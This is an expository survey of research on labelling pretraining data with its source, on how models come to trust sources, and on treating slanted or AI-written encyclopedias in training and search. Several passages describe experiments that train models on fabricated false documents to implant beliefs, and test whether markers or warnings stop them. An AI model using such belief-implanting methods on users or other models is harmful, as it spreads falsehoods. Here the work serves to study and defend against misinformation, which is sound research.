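Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used real web addresses as labels. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens from the DCLM corpus. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's address before each document. They left out the labels for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. Its average score on ten tests matched that of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens, so it needed a third less data.

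Replacing each site's address with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit comes from marking which documents share a site, not from learned associations with names like Wikipedia. Labelling only the largest sites worked less well, which suggests that labels on small sites, such as Conservapedia, are useful too.

Two other groups found that the benefit depends on the prompt. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, with labels on a random 90% of documents. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages with 32 possible sets of grammar rules. They put a label identifying the rules at the start of half of the labelled model's training texts and measured how often the model completed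 a text grammatically.

In the table, every test prompt is unlabelled, as an ordinary user's question would be.

| Experiment | Test prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, with an unlabelled final phase | Five worked examples | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| Gao, labels throughout | Five worked examples | 55.7 | 50.3 |
| Fan | Five worked examples | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| Fan | No examples | 46.7 | 46.9 |
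| Higuchi | 5 tokens | 81% | 0% |
| Higuchi | 50 tokens | 83% | 82% |

Higuchi and colleagues attribute the failure on short prompts to the model's reliance on labels during training. Without labels, a model has to work out the grammar from the text, so it becomes good at using slight clues. Labels give it less practice at this, which leaves it unable to identify the grammar from only five tokens. This could be a problem for chatbots, since people often ask them short questions, although the artificial grammars tested are much simpler than English.

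Fan and colleagues also could not reproduce the gain from an unlabelled final phase, possibly because they used different data and tests. Labelling pages with their FineWeb-Edu quality score or their topic did not help their models. Every page in that corpus had already passed the quality threshold, which may be why the scores added so little. Still, the result supports labelling pages with their site rather than a quality score.

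A developer can also add a source label to the prompt when using the model. The model that Gao and colleagues trained scored 54.7 on a test of common sense when given no label and no worked examples. It scored 60.9 when the prompt began with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6 when it began with 4chan's address. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model several times less likely to produce abusive text. The researchers did not study whether such labels still work after post-training.

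### How a model could learn which sites to trust

A web address does not show whether a site is reliable. The model might learn which sites are reliable if some usually agree with the rest of the corpus and others often contradict it.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested the idea on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave famous people random aliases and wrote definitions matching each alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the "reliable" tag always agreed with questions and answers in the training data, and those with the "unreliable" tag never did.

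The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, all of them correct, without any questions and answers. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs, and it was greater in larger models.

*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with two invented news outlets that described chatbots differently. When one outlet's descriptions matched the other training examples more often, the model learned to repeat that outlet's version.

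The protection was only partial, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model also absorbed some of the false definitions. In one test, it absorbed new definitions more strongly when they had a tag it had never seen than when they had the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result. A model might therefore learn as readily from a newly launched encyclopedia as from an established one.

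In these experiments, "reliable" means that a source helps to predict the rest of the training data. Ruwiki is a fork, and nearly all its articles match Wikipedia's, so its address would probably pass that test easily in a Russian corpus. The label could then make the model more likely to accept the few passages that Ruwiki's editors changed. Baidu Baike's address could also look reliable in a Chinese corpus, because so much other text repeats the same official line.

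A model may be able to learn which sources are reliable without labels. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested Google's PaLM-2 models on claims that fact-checkers had examined. The smallest models agreed with the fact-checkers only slightly more often than chance, while the best larger ones reached 80% accuracy. But larger models store more facts, so they may have classified the claims correctly without learning anything about publishers.

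*KoCo* (2026) describes a newer labelling method and reports that adding a reliable source's label to the prompt significantly improves results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. This suggests the method could help when the developer controls the prompt.

### Whether a label stops a false claim

Labelling text from an alternative encyclopedia would need to keep the site's false claims out of answers to unlabelled questions. Most of the experiments above did not test this. Labelling may not work, because the model uses the same parameters to answer with and without the label. If the prompt doesn't indicate a source, the model may draw on a mixture of everything it has learned, including the labelled text.

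Experiments by Slocum and colleagues support the doubt. Every false document in their main tests began with a meaningless marker, which the program left out of the penalty. The trained models still repeated the false claims when answering questions without the marker. The marker mainly made them less likely to bring up the subject in unrelated conversations.

The researchers also tried explicit warnings. One stated that the document was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false statements, and another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened the models' acceptance of obvious falsehoods, such as the false law of gravity, but had little or no effect on plausible claims. The models could recognise the documents as false when asked, so a failure to understand the warnings does not explain the result.

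One method that did work was to rewrite the material as conversations, each beginning with an instruction to pretend that certain false facts were true. When the researchers removed the instruction for testing, the models no longer accepted the claims. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced the models' acceptance of the claims but did not eliminate it. A developer could similarly turn Conservapedia's articles into conversations in which a user asks for Conservapedia's view, though nobody appears to have tried this.

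These experiments took a model that had finished its normal training and trained it further on concentrated false text. A model that has seen labels on every document since the start of pretraining might use them better. No one appears to have published a test of this with false claims, so developers should not assume that labelling a document with its web address is enough to keep a model from learning its false claims.

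*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes that developers keep false claims in the training data, label each one as false and pair it with a correction. This is more promising than a label alone, because the model also trains on the true statement. However, someone has to find and correct each error, which is practical for a list of known mistakes but not for six million Grokipedia articles.

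A test of any such method should include more than direct questions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. In one set of results, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time when asked directly. But in a card game that depended on the same facts, they made the choice that matched the false answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. A false claim could also affect a decision more than the direct answer suggested.

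The same researchers trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models stopped repeating the inflated number of arrests but still generated claims that people had been arrested for arson. Misleading wording led to these claims even when the training text gave the number as 24 throughout. Labelling or correcting only a wrong figure could therefore leave the slant in place.

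Ruwiki would be a good test case for source labels. Researchers could train three small models on the same Russian corpus, with Ruwiki's changed passages labelled for one model, unlabelled for another and left out for the third. They could then ask each model which country Zburevsky Kut is in, without mentioning a source. If the labelled and unlabelled models gave Ruwiki's answer equally often, labelling would not have reduced Ruwiki's influence on that answer.

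The unlabelled final phase that Gao and colleagues recommend needs care for the same reason. If it includes slanted pages, the model trains on their claims with no label. A developer could leave those pages out of the last 10% of training, but no one has tested how this affects false claims.

### Weights and labels in web search

Search software can apply a weight each time it ranks a passage:

score = relevance × source weight

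If a Grokipedia passage has a relevance of 0.82 and a Wikipedia passage has 0.80, weights of 0.6 and 1 change the scores to 0.49 and 0.80, so the Wikipedia passage comes first. On an obscure subject, Grokipedia's passage may still come first because there is no competing passage. The developer can set a minimum score and have the chatbot say that it found no good source when no passage reaches it.

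The evidence that such ratings improve answers is thin. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a small trial in which a model rated the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers. Its TruthfulQA score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. *The SMeL Test* (2025) offers a better way to check. One of its tasks gives a model a single untrustworthy source that answers the question, and the model should decline to copy it. This resembles a search on an Iranian foundation that finds little besides Grokipedia. Another task gives the model two conflicting sources of very different quality.

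The evidence for merging copies is stronger. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models a claim from a government agency and a conflicting one from social media. When two users' identical posts appeared as separate texts, all the models switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. Showing one user's post twice had nearly the same effect, 30 points, although it added no new source. When the researchers showed the text once and listed both users above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models kept to the government's version.

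A chatbot could therefore show the model one copy of a passage that appears on Wikipedia, Infogalactic and Grokipedia, with a note that the other two sites copied it. Telling the model to ignore repetition helped less. Fine-tuning combined with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%, but the researchers tried this on only one small model. They warn that real search results are much harder to merge than the identical tables they tested.

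Readers need information about sources too. A chatbot could write "Grokipedia (written by AI)" beside a link, which states a fact without judging quality. Such labels may have a side effect, based on research on news warnings. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) reports that in earlier studies, warnings made people believe the flagged false stories less but unflagged false stories more. Marking some verified stories as true reduced this problem.

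If a chatbot labels only Grokipedia, users may likewise assume that unlabelled sites are reliable. Labelling every encyclopedia would be safer, for example as "written by volunteers" or "reviewed under Chinese law". The news studies tested warnings about accuracy, so neutral labels could have a smaller effect.

### A procedure for each kind of encyclopedia

These methods suggest a different treatment for each kind of alternative encyclopedia. In the table, "tested" means researchers have tried the step, not that they have shown that it makes a chatbot's answers less slanted.

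| Encyclopedia | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forks, such as Ruwiki and Infogalactic | Compare each page with Wikipedia's past versions to find the changed passages | Tested on Ruwiki |
| | Merge the copied text with Wikipedia's and keep Wikipedia's version | Merging tested; choice of version inferred |
| | Give politically changed passages a low weight, or remove them | Inferred |
| Declared viewpoint, such as Conservapedia and RationalWiki | Keep the articles and label them with the site's address | Tested for general ability, not for slant |
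| | Leave them out of the unlabelled final phase | Inferred |
| | In search, use them mainly for questions about that viewpoint, and name the site in the answer | Inferred |
| State-regulated, such as Baidu Baike | Keep most entries, but lower the weight of those on leaders, protests and similar subjects | Slant measured; weighting inferred |
| | On those subjects, count the encyclopedia and state media as roughly one source | Inferred |
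| AI-written, such as Grokipedia | Match every page against Wikipedia, whatever its licence notice says | Tested |
| | Give rewritten passages a low weight until someone has checked them | Inferred |
| | In search, merge copies and tell readers that AI wrote the page | Merging tested on artificial examples; notice inferred |

Forks are the easiest to handle, because Wikipedia already supplies nearly everything a developer would lose by leaving them out. A small team with a classifier could review the small share of articles that Ruwiki's editors changed. The same steps should work for Qiuwen Baike, but the reviewers would need to know what Chinese law restricts.

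For Conservapedia and RationalWiki, the aim is a model that can describe each site's views without adopting them. Both sites are small, so a developer who doubts that labels will work could convert all their articles into conversations in which a user asks for the site's view. The developer should treat both sites the same way, even if RationalWiki's articles seem more accurate, because both are written from a viewpoint.

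Baidu Baike needs more selective treatment because its harmless entries would be hard to replace. Lowering the weight of its political entries helps only if the corpus has other text on the same subjects, so a developer should also add Chinese-language sources from outside the mainland.

Grokipedia also changes over time, so a developer should store the date of each copy along with its address. If Grok has since corrected an error, the developer should replace the older copy with the newer one instead of keeping both in the corpus.
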